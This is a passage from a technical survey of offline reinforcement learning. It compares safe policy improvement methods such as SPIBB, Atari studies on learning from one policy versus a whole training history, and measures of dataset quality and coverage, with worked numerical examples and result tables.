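so η = 0.9 means a source 90% of the way from random to optimal. The researchers construct it in two stages. They first turn the true action values into a policy that favours better actions but sometimes takes worse ones, and adjust its randomness until its performance is halfway between the target and the optimum. They then repeatedly pick a random state and move 0.1 of probability from its best action to another action, until performance falls to the target. If random performance is 0.2 and optimal performance is 0.6, for example, η = 0.5 gives a target of 0.4. The first stage brings the policy down to 0.5 and the second to 0.4.

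The experiment crosses nine values of η, from 0.1 to 0.9, with eight dataset sizes, from 10 to 2,000 trajectories. The whole procedure ran 100,000 times, with a new problem, new sources and new datasets each time. Each learned policy's score is the share of the gap it closed, and the paper reports the mean score over all runs and over the worst 1% of runs.

The first stage of construction leaves the best action as the most likely one in every state, so part of any improvement could be denoising, and the benchmark includes no behavior-cloned policy that would show how much.

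η affects both the quality of the source and the data it produces. A weak source acts almost randomly and tries every action often, while a strong one rarely tries alternatives. Each trajectory continues until it reaches the goal, so a weak source also produces more transitions for the same number of trajectories. A weak source is therefore easier to improve on and also gives the learner more data and broader coverage.

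### Better on average, worse in the worst runs

Laroche and colleagues compared SPIBB with Basic RL and three earlier methods:

- High-confidence policy improvement (HCPI), by Thomas and colleagues, trains a policy on part of the data and mixes it with the source in different proportions. It estimates each mixture's return from the rest of the data and picks the one with the highest lower confidence bound.
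- Robust MDP chooses the policy with the best worst-case performance over all models that are consistent with the data.
- Reward-adjusted MDP (RaMDP) subtracts κ/√N from the estimated reward of an action with N samples, which discourages rarely tried actions.

The versions of Robust MDP and RaMDP in this comparison come from Petrik and colleagues. In theory, both methods return the source policy unless the new policy passes a safety test. The new policies never passed, so Laroche and colleagues report those policies' results without the test. They also tuned the other methods generously. The best setting for HCPI corresponded to a confidence level of only 10%, and the best κ for RaMDP was 0.003, whereas the theoretical value was about 100.

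The results for the weakest and strongest sources were as follows.

| Method | Mean, weak source (η = 0.1) | Mean, strong source (η = 0.9) | Worst 1%, strong source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic RL | Among the best two | Fourth, close behind | Unsafe |
| RaMDP | Among the best two | Second | Unsafe |
| SPIBB | Too cautious with few data, then catches up | Third | Safe, allowing for small losses |
| Relaxed SPIBB | Too cautious with few data, then catches up | First | Safe, allowing for small losses |
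| HCPI and Robust MDP | Behind the leaders | Behind the leaders | Unsafe |

With the weak source, the worst runs of Basic RL and RaMDP were also better than those of the other methods, so SPIBB's caution didn't help. Across the whole grid, RaMDP was unsafe for strong sources and small datasets, while relaxed SPIBB was safe almost everywhere.

Basic RL fails in its worst runs because it overestimates actions that succeeded by luck. Suppose an action reaches the goal one time in ten and the source has tried it once. There is a 10% chance that this try succeeded, in which case the model estimates that the action always reaches the goal. If the data contain twenty such actions, there is an 88% chance that at least one gets this estimate. Basic RL chooses the actions with the highest estimates, so it favours these overestimated ones. SPIBB does not raise an action's probability above the source's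 until the data contain enough samples of it.

A second experiment, on a 5 × 5 grid, supports this explanation. Basic RL had catastrophic runs even with large datasets when the source policy took some actions very rarely. When a uniformly random policy collected the data, Basic RL was safe with 100 or more trajectories. Robust MDP failed on the grid for the opposite reason. Its policy stayed in the middle, where data were plentiful, rather than heading for the goal.

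The scoring formula also makes failures look worse when the source policy is strong. Suppose a learner gets 98% of the way from random to optimal performance in 97% of runs and performs at random level in the other 3%.

| | Weak source (η = 0.1) | Strong source (η = 0.9) |
|---|---|---|
| Mean share of the gap closed | 0.95 | 0.51 |
| Worst 1% | −0.11 | −9 |

The learner is the same in both columns. If it falls to random level, it loses little relative to an almost random source but nearly all of what a strong source had achieved. A share of −0.5 at η = 0.9 means only a fall from 90% to 85% of the way to optimal. Laroche and colleagues call such a score "still a good performance" and say that their theorem predicts the loss, but a bound of 236 would permit any loss.

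Two later experiments at η = 0.9 found a similar split between average and worst-case results. Both added a second goal after constructing the source policy, which gave learners more room to improve. *Safe Policy Improvement with Soft Baseline Bootstrapping* (Nadjahi, Laroche and Tachet des Combes, 2019) reported that Basic RL and RaMDP had the best means but were unsafe. *Safe Policy Improvement Approaches and their Limitations* (Scholl, Dietrich and colleagues, 2022) reported results from 10,000 trials. Methods that penalise uncertain actions had the best means, while methods that restrict changes to the source policy had the best worst-1% results when data were scarce.

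### Counts, thresholds and larger problems

The main objection to SPIBB is that counts do not carry over to large problems. If states are continuous, the same state almost never occurs twice, so SPIBB would copy the source everywhere. For the simulated helicopter, Laroche and colleagues replaced counts with *pseudo-counts*. Each recorded use of an action adds between 0 and 1 to its pseudo-count, depending on how close the recorded state was to the current one. With 300 runs per setting, a neural-network version of SPIBB beat the source's mean at thresholds of 1 and above, and the mean of its worst 10% at thresholds of 8 and above.

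The guarantee does not cover pseudo-counts. They also require a sensible measure of distance, which is easier to find for positions and speeds than for camera images. Computing them took about 20 minutes for 10,000 transitions, and the time grows with the square of the dataset's size, so a million transitions would take about 139 days at the same speed.

Nadjahi and colleagues found that lowering the threshold raised SPIBB's mean performance but made it less safe. They chose 10 as the best compromise after testing the resulting policies in the true environment, which someone working offline cannot do. Scholl and colleagues showed that calculating the threshold from the guarantee isn't practical either. In their 25-state problem, a boat tries to stay close to a waterfall without going over. A random policy scores 20.7, their source policy 29.5 and the optimal policy 43.1. To guarantee that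 the learner would score at most 8 points below the source policy, they calculated a threshold of 1,832,114, but that figure corresponds to δ = 0.95. For the δ of 0.05 that they intended, the formula gives about 2.07 million. Even with that threshold, the guaranteed score would be only 21.5, which is 0.8 points above the random policy's.

One response is to replace the hard threshold with a budget. Nadjahi and colleagues' Soft-SPIBB allows changes to any action but charges more for poorly sampled ones:

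sum over actions of e(s, a) × |new probability − source probability| ≤ ε

The error term e(s, a) shrinks in proportion to 1/√N. In the four-action example, moving 0.1 of probability from action 2 to action 4 uses 0.060 units of the error budget, compared with 0.054 for moving it to action 3. The promising action 4 can therefore gain some probability despite having only eight samples. In the random problems, Soft-SPIBB had a better mean and better worst runs than SPIBB. It was slightly unsafe only at η = 0.9 with fewer than 20 trajectories.

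However, Scholl and colleagues showed that its safety proof fails. The proof assumes that uncertainty cannot grow too much from one step to the next. But if an action leads to n states equally often, each has only about 1/n as many samples, and its error term is about √n times as large. With a discount factor of 0.95, two next states are enough to break the assumption. Scholl and colleagues proved safety for a corrected version, which must also look at least as good as the source according to the recorded returns. In the boat problem, with a million steps of data and a guaranteed score of 21.5, the corrected version's worst 1% of runs averaged between 32.1 and 35.4, depending on the error formula.

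Another response is to tighten the bound without changing the algorithm. In *More for Less*, Wienhöft, Suilen and colleagues (2023) treat an action with many possible outcomes as a chain of two-way choices. The required number of samples then grows with the logarithm of the number of states, instead of roughly in proportion to that number. This helps most in large problems. In the 50-state problems, even deleting the factor 2^|S| from the original formula would leave a threshold of about 12 million for a ζ of 0.1.

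More recent methods avoid counts or add other protections. *SNPL* (2025) calculates lower confidence bounds for a set of candidate policies and returns the source if none passes, much as HCPI does. *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Galesloot, Rhemrev and Jansen, 2026) addresses the danger of falling back on an unsafe source. Its *shield* uses the data to calculate a worst-case probability that each action will lead to an unsafe state before the agent reaches its target. It removes overly risky actions from both the source and the learned policy.

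Galesloot and colleagues tested the shield on four problems with up to 118,000 states, using 1,000 runs and thresholds between 3 and 7. It generally improved both average and worst-case performance when data were scarce. In the largest problem, a maze with two moving ghosts, the worst 1% of runs with the shield beat the average without it at every dataset size. But the shielded learners had extra information that the method requires, namely a list of unsafe states and knowledge of which transitions are possible. SPIBB's own guarantee of improvement is still vacuous at such low thresholds.

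## One trained agent or a whole training history: opposite results on Atari

The safe-improvement experiments used one fixed policy to collect each dataset. A log can also cover an agent's entire training, from its first random moves to its final level of skill, and so contain many policies. Two studies of Atari video games, both first released in 2019, tested ordinary Q-learning methods on these two kinds of log and reached opposite conclusions. The best of these methods usually beat the best policy in the data when trained on a whole history, but the same methods mostly did worse than the agent that produced the data when that agent was fixed. Both studies predate CQL and IQL, and their disagreement goes back to an experiment on simulated robots.

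### Four datasets from simulated robots

In their work on extrapolation error, Fujimoto and colleagues used DDPG to build four datasets for each of three tasks in MuJoCo, a physics simulator. The tasks involved a hopping robot, a two-legged walker and a running "half cheetah". DDPG is a form of Q-learning for continuous actions in which a second network learns to choose the action.

| Dataset | Who collected the data | Transitions | Noise in the actions |
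|---|---|---|---|
| Final buffer | One agent during its whole training | 1 million | Gaussian, scale 0.5 |
| Concurrent | One agent during training, while a second agent learned from the same data | 1 million | Gaussian, scale 0.1 |
| Imitation | A trained expert | 1 million | None reported |
| Imperfect demonstrations | A trained expert | 100,000 | 30% random actions, Gaussian noise of scale 0.3 on the rest |

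On each of the first three datasets, a new DDPG agent trained only on the log did much worse than the agent that collected it. The failure on the final buffer was surprising, because the heavy noise and long training were meant to give broad coverage. On the expert's data, the new agent soon preferred actions the expert never took, and its value estimates diverged.

BCQ, Fujimoto and colleagues' method, matched or beat the average recorded return on all four datasets. Behaviour cloning beat BCQ only on the expert's data. On the imperfect demonstrations, cloning did poorly, while BCQ beat the noisy demonstrator by a wide margin.

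Cloning may have done poorly there because the random actions, unlike the Gaussian errors, do not average out. If they are spread evenly around zero, a clone that minimises squared error learns about 70% of the expert's torque in every state, which may be too weak to keep a robot upright. BCQ can instead pick out individual recorded actions that worked. But BCQ was compared with the average return of the noisy recordings, so the result does not show that it beat the expert without the noise.

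In a smaller test, Fujimoto and colleagues recorded 5,000 steps of purely random behaviour on two simple problems, swinging up a pendulum and reaching with a two-joint arm. BCQ learned to solve both, and so did DDPG, even without any restraint. Random actions were enough to explore these small problems, so DDPG had few unfamiliar actions to misjudge.

### How BCQ limits the choice of actions

For each state, BCQ draws several candidate actions, ten in these experiments, from its model of the recorded actions. A second network adjusts each candidate towards a higher estimated value, but only within a small fixed range, and BCQ picks the candidate with the highest estimated value. It chooses the next action in its training target the same way, which keeps most overrated, untried actions out of the maximum.

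BCQ also trains two value networks and combines their estimates for each candidate:

value used in the target = 0.75 × the lower estimate + 0.25 × the higher estimate

If the two networks estimate 10 and 20, the target uses 12.5 instead of the average, 15. Networks tend to disagree most where data are scarce, so this rule steers the policy towards states that the data cover well.

When Fujimoto and colleagues let the second network move candidate actions further from the expert's, performance dropped and the value estimates became less stable. They also tried replacing the imitation model with a group of up to ten value networks and choosing the action on which the networks agreed most. The estimates became stable, but the agent still strayed from the expert's actions and did worse than BCQ.

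### Learning from an agent's whole history

Agarwal, Schuurmans and Norouzi (2020), in *An Optimistic Perspective on Offline Reinforcement Learning*, argued that a large and varied log makes such restraints unnecessary. They trained five DQN (deep Q-network) agents, which use Q-learning to play from screen images, on each of 60 Atari games. They saved everything the agents experienced and released it as the DQN Replay Dataset. Each agent played 200 million frames and chose a new action every fourth frame, so the dataset holds 50 million transitions per agent and about 15 billion in total.

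Each offline learner trained on the log of one agent. Besides DQN itself, the study tested two methods that output many values per action:

- QR-DQN predicts the distribution of possible returns, represented here by 200 numbers, and chooses the action with the highest mean.
- REM (random ensemble mixture), which Agarwal and colleagues introduced, keeps 200 separate estimates of each action's value. For every small batch of data it draws random weights, mixes the estimates and trains the mixture.

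If REM had only three estimates, say 8, 10 and 15, and the weights were 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3, it would train their weighted average, 11.1. The next batch would use different weights. Every such mixture has to be consistent with the recorded rewards, so no single estimate can drift far on its own. When it plays, REM uses the plain average of the estimates.

As in the source-normalised score, a random policy gets 0%, but here 100% is the score of the fully trained DQN agent instead of the average of the log. This standard is demanding because much of the log comes from weaker, earlier versions of the agent. The learners trained for either as many updates as the original agent or five times as many. Each cell gives the median score over the 60 games, then the number of games in which the learner beat the fully trained agent.

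| Offline learner | Same number of updates | Five times as many updates |
|---|---|---|
| DQN, original optimiser | 74.4%, 10 games | 83.4%, 17 games |
| DQN, Adam optimiser | 104.6%, 39 games | 111.9%, 41 games |
| Ensemble trained on its average target | 88.6%, 24 games | 112.1%, 43 games |
| QR-DQN | 115.0%, 44 games | 118.9%, 45 games |
| REM | 103.7%, 35 games | 123.8%, 49 games |

None of these methods is designed to keep the policy close to the recorded actions, and behaviour cloning did poorly on the same logs, so imitation does not explain the gains. Agarwal and colleagues attribute behaviour cloning's poor results to the mixture of policies in the logs.

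A better optimiser explains a good part of these gains. An optimiser is the rule that turns errors into changes in a network's weights. The source agents used an older one, RMSProp. Switching offline DQN to Adam raised its median from 83.4% to 111.9%, closing 28.5 of the 40.4 points between the RMSProp version and REM. The offline learners did produce better policies than the log contained, but some of them had a better training procedure than the agent they were compared with. An online DQN agent trained with Adam would have been a stronger baseline.

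The offline learners also benefited from how their final scores were chosen. Agarwal and colleagues tested each learner in the game at regular intervals and reported its best result, because performance eventually declined with further training. A truly offline setting would not allow these tests. Training a learner for five times as many updates also gave it five times as many chances at a good result. This cannot explain all of the improvement, since QR-DQN beat the source on 44 games with the same number of updates and tests.

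### Learning from one partly trained agent

In response, Fujimoto, Conti and colleagues used data from a single policy in *Benchmarking Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2019). They considered this more realistic because deployed systems generally run one policy for a fixed period. They trained a DQN agent on each of nine Atari games for 10 million steps, a fifth of the training that Agarwal and colleagues had used, then froze each agent and used it to collect 10 million new transitions.

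In 80% of episodes, the frozen agent took a random action 20% of the time, and in the rest it did so 0.1% of the time. The log therefore contained both exploration and the agent's best play. Each offline learner trained for 10 million updates, four times as many as the source agent.

DQN, QR-DQN and REM all performed poorly. QR-DQN was clearly the best of the three, but it generally scored below even the noisy source policy. KL-Control, an offline method that penalises departures from a policy cloned from the data, often started well and then collapsed as its value estimates diverged. It did well on Enduro and Seaquest, where the estimates stayed stable.

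Fujimoto, Conti and colleagues also adapted BCQ to Atari, where an agent chooses from at most 18 actions. With so few actions, the imitation model can give each one a probability directly, and no candidates need to be drawn. BCQ may take action a in state s only if

(probability of a) / (probability of the most likely action) > 0.3

This version of BCQ takes the action with the highest estimated value among those that pass the threshold. A threshold of 0 would give ordinary Q-learning, and a threshold of 1 would give imitation. BCQ in this form beat every other offline method on all nine games.

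### What a noise-free yardstick reveals

The plots in this study show two reference levels for each game, the noisy source and the same agent with almost no noise. The gap can be large because random actions spoil long sequences of correct moves, as in the ten-step task. A learner could therefore succeed far more often than the noisy source and still be worse than the policy to which the noise was added.

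BCQ appears to improve on its data when compared with the noisy source, but it only matched the noise-free source on most games. Fujimoto, Conti and colleagues conclude that BCQ achieved something closer to "robust imitation" than to full reinforcement learning.

The threshold nearly guarantees this outcome. In the noisy episodes of an 18-action game, the source takes its preferred action 81.1% of the time and each of the others 1.1% of the time, a ratio of 0.014, far below the threshold of 0.3. Even in a game with three actions, the ratio would be only 0.08. With a perfect imitation model, BCQ would therefore allow only the source's preferred action and reproduce the noise-free source, whatever its value estimates were. The estimates can make a difference only where the imitation model doesn't clearly identify the source's preferred action.

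BCQ's advantage over the noisy source could therefore come almost entirely from removing the noise. The study did not include the obvious comparison, a clone that always takes the most likely action. A lower threshold would have let BCQ consider more actions, but it would also have had to rely on value estimates for actions that make up about 1% of the data.

### What can explain the opposite results

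The two studies differ in much more than the number of policies in the log. Agarwal and colleagues ran two further experiments that help narrow down the explanation. In one, they drew random trajectories from the full training history for five games, which kept the mixture of policies but reduced the amount of data. In the other, they used only the first 20 million frames of each agent's training, which reduced both the amount and the quality of the data.

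| | Full history | Random 10% of it | First 20 million frames | One frozen agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transitions | 50 million | 5 million | 5 million | 10 million |
| Policies | All stages of training | All stages of training | Early stages only | One |
| Random actions | 1% after an initial phase | 1% after an initial phase | 1% after an initial phase | 20% in most episodes, 0.1% in the rest |
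| Yardstick | Fully trained agent | Fully trained agent | Best policy in those frames | Frozen agent, with and without noise |
| QR-DQN and REM | Better on 45 and 49 of 60 games | About equal on most of 5 games | Better on most games | Generally worse, even than the noisy agent |

Dataset size alone cannot explain the contrast, because QR-DQN and REM did well with 5 million transitions from a training history and badly with 10 million from one agent. The skill of the agents that collected the data cannot explain it alone either, because the agents that produced the first 20 million frames had trained for only half as long as the frozen one.

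The methods failed on the frozen agent's data, which contained more random actions, so a lack of noise is unlikely to be the cause. The choice of baseline doesn't explain the opposite results either. Agarwal and colleagues compared their learners with the best policy in the log, while QR-DQN in the other study mostly fell short of an easier, noisy baseline.

That leaves the variety of policies as the most plausible explanation. When a trained agent takes a random action, it usually returns to its normal behaviour on the next step, so its log contains isolated deviations but few sustained ones. An agent that is still learning may prefer one action for a while, follow it up consistently, discover that it was a mistake and switch to another. Its log therefore records the results of many actions that looked good but were mistakes, information that an offline Q-learner otherwise lacks.

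The two studies cannot prove this, because they differed in more than the variety of their data. They used different sets of games and different training settings. For example, QR-DQN had 200 outputs per action in one study and 50 in the other. Agarwal and colleagues scored each learner by its best result during training, whereas Fujimoto, Conti and colleagues plotted performance throughout, so a learner that peaked early and then collapsed would look better in Agarwal's study. A clean comparison would use the same games, algorithms, number of transitions and scoring rule, and change only whether the data came from one policy or many.

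In *The Difficulty of Passive Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Ostrovski, Castro and Dabney (2021) came closer to such a comparison. They paired an active agent, which plays and learns, with a passive agent that learns only from the active agent's data. In one version, they trained an agent for a while and then copied it exactly. The copy continued to learn, either from fresh games played by the frozen original or from the original's last million stored transitions, which came from a series of slightly different policies.

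The copy started with all of the original's skill, but in both cases it lost that skill on all but the easiest games. It declined more slowly with the stored transitions, even though there were fewer of them. This supports the idea that variety matters, but also shows that a short stretch of training history does not provide enough of it. Measuring that variety, rather than inferring it from how the data were collected, was a separate problem.

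Ostrovski and colleagues ran other tests relevant to the remaining differences. When the active agent took more random actions, the passive agent performed better relative to it, which confirms that the heavy noise in the frozen agent's data should have helped. A larger store of past data mostly delayed the passive agent's decline. More updates on the same data made the passive agent perform worse, so insufficient training was not the problem. The gap between the two agents shrank substantially when the passive agent generated 10% to 20% of its training data, and disappeared when it generated half.

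The copy collapsed just as badly when Ostrovski and colleagues trained it only to predict the value of the original's own behaviour, so the maximum in the Q-learning target was not the only cause. It learned accurate values for the common actions but sometimes overrated the rare ones, and it acted on those errors. *An Empirical Study of Implicit Regularization in Deep Offline RL* (2022) reports a milder result from the same kind of test. On most games, performance also fell when the learner only estimated the source's values, but less than with Q-learning.

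### The algorithm matters most when data are scarce

Agarwal and colleagues also repeated the final-buffer experiment on the simulated robots. Offline DDPG again did badly, but TD3, a successor to DDPG that uses the lower of two value estimates, clearly beat the source and performed about as well as BCQ. The original failure was therefore partly due to the choice of DDPG. However, the source was easier to beat than on Atari, because its score was its average return over all of training, including exploration noise.

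Even with varied data, QR-DQN and REM deteriorated drastically when trained on only a random 1% of the Atari history, or 500,000 transitions. Kumar, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, showed that CQL could still learn from such small samples. Seno and Imai (2021), in *d3rlpy*, repeated the test with ten training runs per method and added BCQ. The table gives raw game scores. The REM scores come from Kumar and colleagues, and the rest come from Seno and Imai.

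| Game, 1% of the history | QR-DQN | REM | BCQ | CQL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | −16.6 | −6.9 | 13.8 | 16.3 |
| Breakout | 9.0 | 11.0 | 40.7 | 89.8 |
| Q\*bert | 696 | 343 | 8,059 | 15,792 |
| Seaquest | 603 | 500 | 1,005 | 821 |
| Asterix | 551 | 387 | 857 | 1,637 |

In Pong, a negative score means that the agent loses. BCQ and CQL won comfortably, while QR-DQN and REM lost. All four methods learned from the same data, produced by the same mixture of policies, so the likely reason for the difference is that BCQ and CQL restrain the agent from choosing untried actions.

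CQL's advantage shrank with more data. With 10% of the history, Kumar and colleagues found CQL ahead on Pong, Breakout and Q\*bert, but REM ahead on Seaquest and QR-DQN ahead on Asterix. CQL's own score on Asterix fell from 592 to 156 with ten times as much data, so a result on a single game is weak evidence for any method. Seno and Imai's scores also come from the best policy found during training, and identifying that policy again required testing in the game.

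## Separating how good the data are from how much they cover

Using a worse policy to collect the data usually also changes which states and actions the data cover, as in the safe-improvement experiments. In an experiment that tracks only quality, an effect of coverage can therefore look like an effect of quality. Variety in the data probably explains why the two Atari studies got opposite results, but neither study measured it.

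In *A Dataset Perspective on Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021, revised 2022), Schweighofer and colleagues gave each dataset one score for quality and another for coverage. They trained nine algorithms on 150 datasets to find out which algorithms' performance depends on which score.

### Two scores for one dataset

*Trajectory quality* (TQ) places the dataset's mean return between that of a random policy and that of the best policy found during online training:

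TQ = (mean return of the dataset − random return) / (best online return − random return)

*State-action coverage* (SACo) counts the distinct pairs of state and action in the dataset. It divides this number by the count in an equally large replay dataset, which contains everything an agent did while it was learning:

SACo = distinct pairs in the dataset / distinct pairs in the replay data

SACo can exceed 1, because some datasets cover more than the replay data do.

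Suppose every run of a small deterministic task lasts five steps, a random policy earns an average return of 2, and the best policy earns 10. An expert repeats the same run four times, so its 20 transitions contain five distinct state-action pairs. Replay data of the same size contain 16. The expert's dataset then has a TQ of (10 − 2) / (10 − 2) = 1 and a SACo of 5/16 = 0.31. If random errors change the expert's four returns to 10, 8, 6 and 8, which average 8, and raise the number of distinct pairs to ten, TQ falls to (8 − 2) / (10 − 2) = 0.75 and SACo rises to 10/16 = 0.63.

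Counting distinct pairs is a crude measure, because a pair visited once counts as much as a pair visited a thousand times. If one pair makes up 991 of 1,000 visits and nine others occur once each, the count is 10. A measure based on entropy, which accounts for how evenly the visits are spread, gives an effective number of 1.07. Schweighofer and colleagues repeated their analysis with entropy and found similar patterns, though the datasets' scores were much closer together.

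### Which algorithms need which property

The researchers trained a DQN agent online in each of six environments and collected data in five ways:

- Random: a random policy acts.
- Expert: the agent's final policy acts without exploration.
- Mixed: 80% of the data come from the random dataset and 20% from the expert one.
- Noisy: the expert takes a random action 20% of the time.
- Replay: the dataset contains everything the agent did during training.

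The environments were two classic control problems, two grid worlds and two simplified Atari games. Five repetitions of each combination gave 150 datasets, each with 100,000 transitions, or 2 million for the simplified Atari games. Training each of nine algorithms five times on every dataset gave 6,750 runs.

The algorithms included BC and the DQN family (DQN, QR-DQN and REM). Two others estimated the values of the source's behaviour and then chose the action with the highest estimate. The last three, BCQ, CQL and CRR (critic-regularised regression), keep the learner close to the data. CRR clones only the recorded actions with favourable value estimates.

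The table gives results for two environments. In MountainCar, a weak car has to rock back and forth to climb out of a valley, and in LavaGap, an agent crosses a grid through a gap in a strip of lava. The learners' scores use the same scale as TQ, so a learner that scores above TQ improves on the data's mean return.

| Environment and data | TQ | SACo | BC | DQN | BCQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MountainCar, random | 0.00 | 0.26 | 0.00 | 0.42 | 0.42 |
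| MountainCar, mixed | 0.20 | 0.45 | 0.10 | 0.85 | 0.90 |
| MountainCar, replay | 0.61 | 1.00 | 0.56 | 0.86 | 0.85 |
| MountainCar, noisy | 0.39 | 1.14 | 0.46 | 0.86 | 0.81 |
| MountainCar, expert | 0.71 | 0.27 | 0.79 | 0.58 | 0.80 |
| LavaGap, random | 0.00 | 1.35 | 0.11 | 0.91 | 0.88 |
| LavaGap, mixed | 0.09 | 1.32 | 0.21 | 1.06 | 0.75 |
| LavaGap, replay | 0.75 | 1.00 | 0.81 | 0.91 | 0.71 |
| LavaGap, noisy | 0.76 | 0.97 | 0.85 | 0.57 | 0.66 |
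| LavaGap, expert | 0.72 | 0.08 | 0.65 | 0.12 | 0.65 |

Random behaviour gives the widest coverage in LavaGap but the narrowest in MountainCar, where a car that accelerates at random stays near the bottom of the valley. Making a policy worse can therefore widen or narrow coverage, depending on the task. Across all 150 datasets, TQ and SACo were uncorrelated.

LavaGap is a nearly clean test of coverage. Its noisy and expert datasets have similar TQ, but the noisy one covers twelve times as much. DQN scored 0.57 on the noisy data and 0.12 on the expert data, while BCQ scored about the same on both. In MountainCar, the random and expert datasets have almost equal SACo but very different TQ, and BC scored 0 on the random data and 0.79 on the expert data. This comparison is less clean because the two datasets cover different parts of the valley, and SACo does not distinguish state-action pairs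 on the way to the goal from the rest.

The same pattern held more widely. BC needed high TQ to do well, and the DQN family needed high SACo. BCQ, CQL and CRR did well when either score was high or both were moderate. BCQ is flexible because its imitation threshold allows nearly every action on random data, as DQN does, but little except the expert's own action on expert data, as BC does.

The simplified Space Invaders gave the most extreme result. DQN scored 1.18 and CQL 1.24 when trained on purely random data, both better than the best policy found online. They scored 0.02 and 0.49 when trained on the expert data.

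However, these scores, like some of the Atari scores, are the best results picked by testing in the environment. Schweighofer and colleagues tested each learner 500 times during training and kept the highest average. This probably explains how a clone of a random policy could score 0.11 in LavaGap, and it favors algorithms whose performance fluctuates.

Some of the "expert" datasets also came from poor policies. One CartPole agent, which has to balance a pole, averaged 109 points with its final policy, although it had reached the maximum of 500 earlier in training. One Space Invaders "expert" averaged 2.28, below the 2.83 of a random policy. Measuring TQ reveals such failures even when a dataset is labeled "expert".

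The scope is limited too. SACo assumes a deterministic environment, but the two Atari-like games repeat the agent's previous action 10% of the time. All six environments have a small set of discrete actions. Simulated robots have continuous states and actions, so the researchers had to sort the values into bins before counting. On those tasks, algorithms came close to the online agent only with large amounts of expert data, so wide coverage compensated much less for low quality.

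### Diluting good runs with poor ones

A mixed dataset can contain excellent behaviour and still have a very low average return. In one of the CartPole datasets, 80,000 transitions came from random episodes of about 22 steps and 20,000 from expert episodes of about 500 steps, which makes roughly 3,600 random episodes and 40 expert ones. The expert supplied 20% of the transitions but about 1% of the episodes. Since every step earns one point, the mean return was only 27. A stated proportion of expert data is therefore ambiguous unless it is clear whether it refers to transitions or episodes.

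Hong, Agrawal and colleagues (2023) argue in *Harnessing Mixed Offline Reinforcement Learning Datasets via Trajectory Weighting* that offline methods stay close to the average performance of a mixed dataset, even when most of the recorded behaviour is poor. Some methods aim to guarantee only that the learned policy is no worse than the policy that produced the data, which is a weak guarantee when that policy is poor. Others penalise departures from the recorded behaviour, so they keep the learned policy close to mostly poor behaviour.

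TD3+BC makes the effect easy to calculate. For a recorded action a in state s, its policy π maximises

λ × Q(s, π(s)) − (π(s) − a)²

where λ sets the weight of the value estimate. Suppose that 95% of the recorded actions in a state are −1, 5% are +1, and +1 is the best action. The squared term pulls the policy towards the average, −0.9. If Q rises by k for each unit of action, the best compromise is −0.9 + λk/2, so the policy reaches +1 only if λk is 3.8. With the proportions reversed, the average is +0.9 and a λk of 0.2 is enough. Raising λ would free the learner from the poor data, but would also weaken its protection against extrapolation error.

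Hong and colleagues leave the algorithm alone and change how often it sees each trajectory. They rescale all returns so that the worst trajectory has G = 0 and the best has G = 1, then give each trajectory a weight proportional to

exp(G / α)

A large α leaves the weights nearly equal, and a small α concentrates them on the best trajectories. Training on the weighted data is equivalent to training on data from a better source.

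The researchers also propose the *positive-sided variance*, which measures how much room a dataset leaves for improvement. It is the average of (G − mean)², with every trajectory below the mean counted as 0. If a share p of the trajectories has a return of 1 and the rest have 0, the positive-sided variance is p(1 − p)², which is largest at p = 1/3. The next table applies both formulas to such a dataset, with two illustrative values of α.

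| Share of good trajectories | Mean return | Positive-sided variance | Weighted mean, α = 0.5 | Weighted mean, α = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.01 | 0.010 | 0.07 | 0.996 |
| 5% | 0.05 | 0.045 | 0.28 | 0.999 |
| 10% | 0.10 | 0.081 | 0.45 | 1.000 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.125 | 0.88 | 1.000 |

At 1%, the best trajectories are furthest above the mean, but the positive-sided variance is lowest because there are so few of them. This variance depends on both how much better the better behaviour is and how much evidence of it the data contain.

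Hong and colleagues tested the weighting with BC, CQL, IQL and TD3+BC on 62 datasets from D4RL. With ordinary sampling, the three value-based methods achieved only part of the possible improvement on mixed data. Weighting significantly improved all four algorithms where good trajectories were rare, and matched or beat ordinary sampling on regular datasets. It did not help when hardly any trajectories were much better than the mean.

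Weighting is largely a soft form of filtering, as the improvement for BC illustrates. It raises the quality of the training data but reduces their coverage. If 10 of 1,000 trajectories are good and α is 0.1, the learner trains almost entirely on those 10 and may overfit to them.

Weighting by return also favors lucky trajectories, as filtered BC does in the earlier gambling example, so the supporting theory assumes a deterministic environment. A second version corrects for lucky starting positions by subtracting the average return expected from each trajectory's first state. Suppose runs from an easy start average 90 and runs from a hard start average 20. A return of 95 from the easy start is only 5 above average, while a return of 50 from the hard start is 30 above, so the second trajectory gets more weight. In tests, weighting could still help in environments with random transitions, although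 the theory does not cover them.

*Beyond Uniform Sampling* (2023) extends the dilution test by mixing 1%, 5%, 10% or 50% of medium or expert trajectories into random data for simulated robots. It replaces the fixed formula with a learned weighting function. It also adds datasets whose trajectories start from very different states, to reflect cases such as self-driving, where the drivers who record data start in many different places.

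### A better source, a worse learner

A study of taxi fleets, a more realistic problem, shows that data quality and coverage can conflict. *Learning to Control Autonomous Fleets from Observation via Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Schmidt, Gammelli and colleagues, 2023) simulates fleets of self-driving taxis using trip records from Brooklyn, Shenzhen and San Francisco. The policy decides what share of the idle cars to send to each area, and the reward is the operator's profit.

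Two sources came from different stages of online training. The medium source earned about 75% of the fully trained agent's profit, and the high source about 90%. The third followed a fixed greedy rule that matches idle cars to forecast demand. CQL trained on 10,000 transitions from each source. The last column uses the fully trained online agent in place of the unknown optimum.

| City and source | Spread of actions | Source's profit (thousand dollars) | Learner's profit | Share of the gap closed |
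|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brooklyn, medium | 0.42 | 42.6 | 53.1 | 0.78 |
| Brooklyn, high | 0.16 | 50.2 | 52.0 | 0.31 |
| Brooklyn, greedy | 0.03 | 49.6 | 50.9 | 0.20 |
| Shenzhen, medium | 0.50 | 45.8 | 61.6 | 0.96 |
| Shenzhen, high | 0.25 | 56.1 | 59.7 | 0.58 |
| Shenzhen, greedy | 0.03 | 55.9 | 57.8 | 0.30 |
| San Francisco, medium | 0.64 | 11.6 | 14.2 | 0.81 |
| San Francisco, high | 0.47 | 13.6 | 14.3 | 0.58 |
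| San Francisco, greedy | 0.04 | 13.1 | 13.6 | 0.29 |

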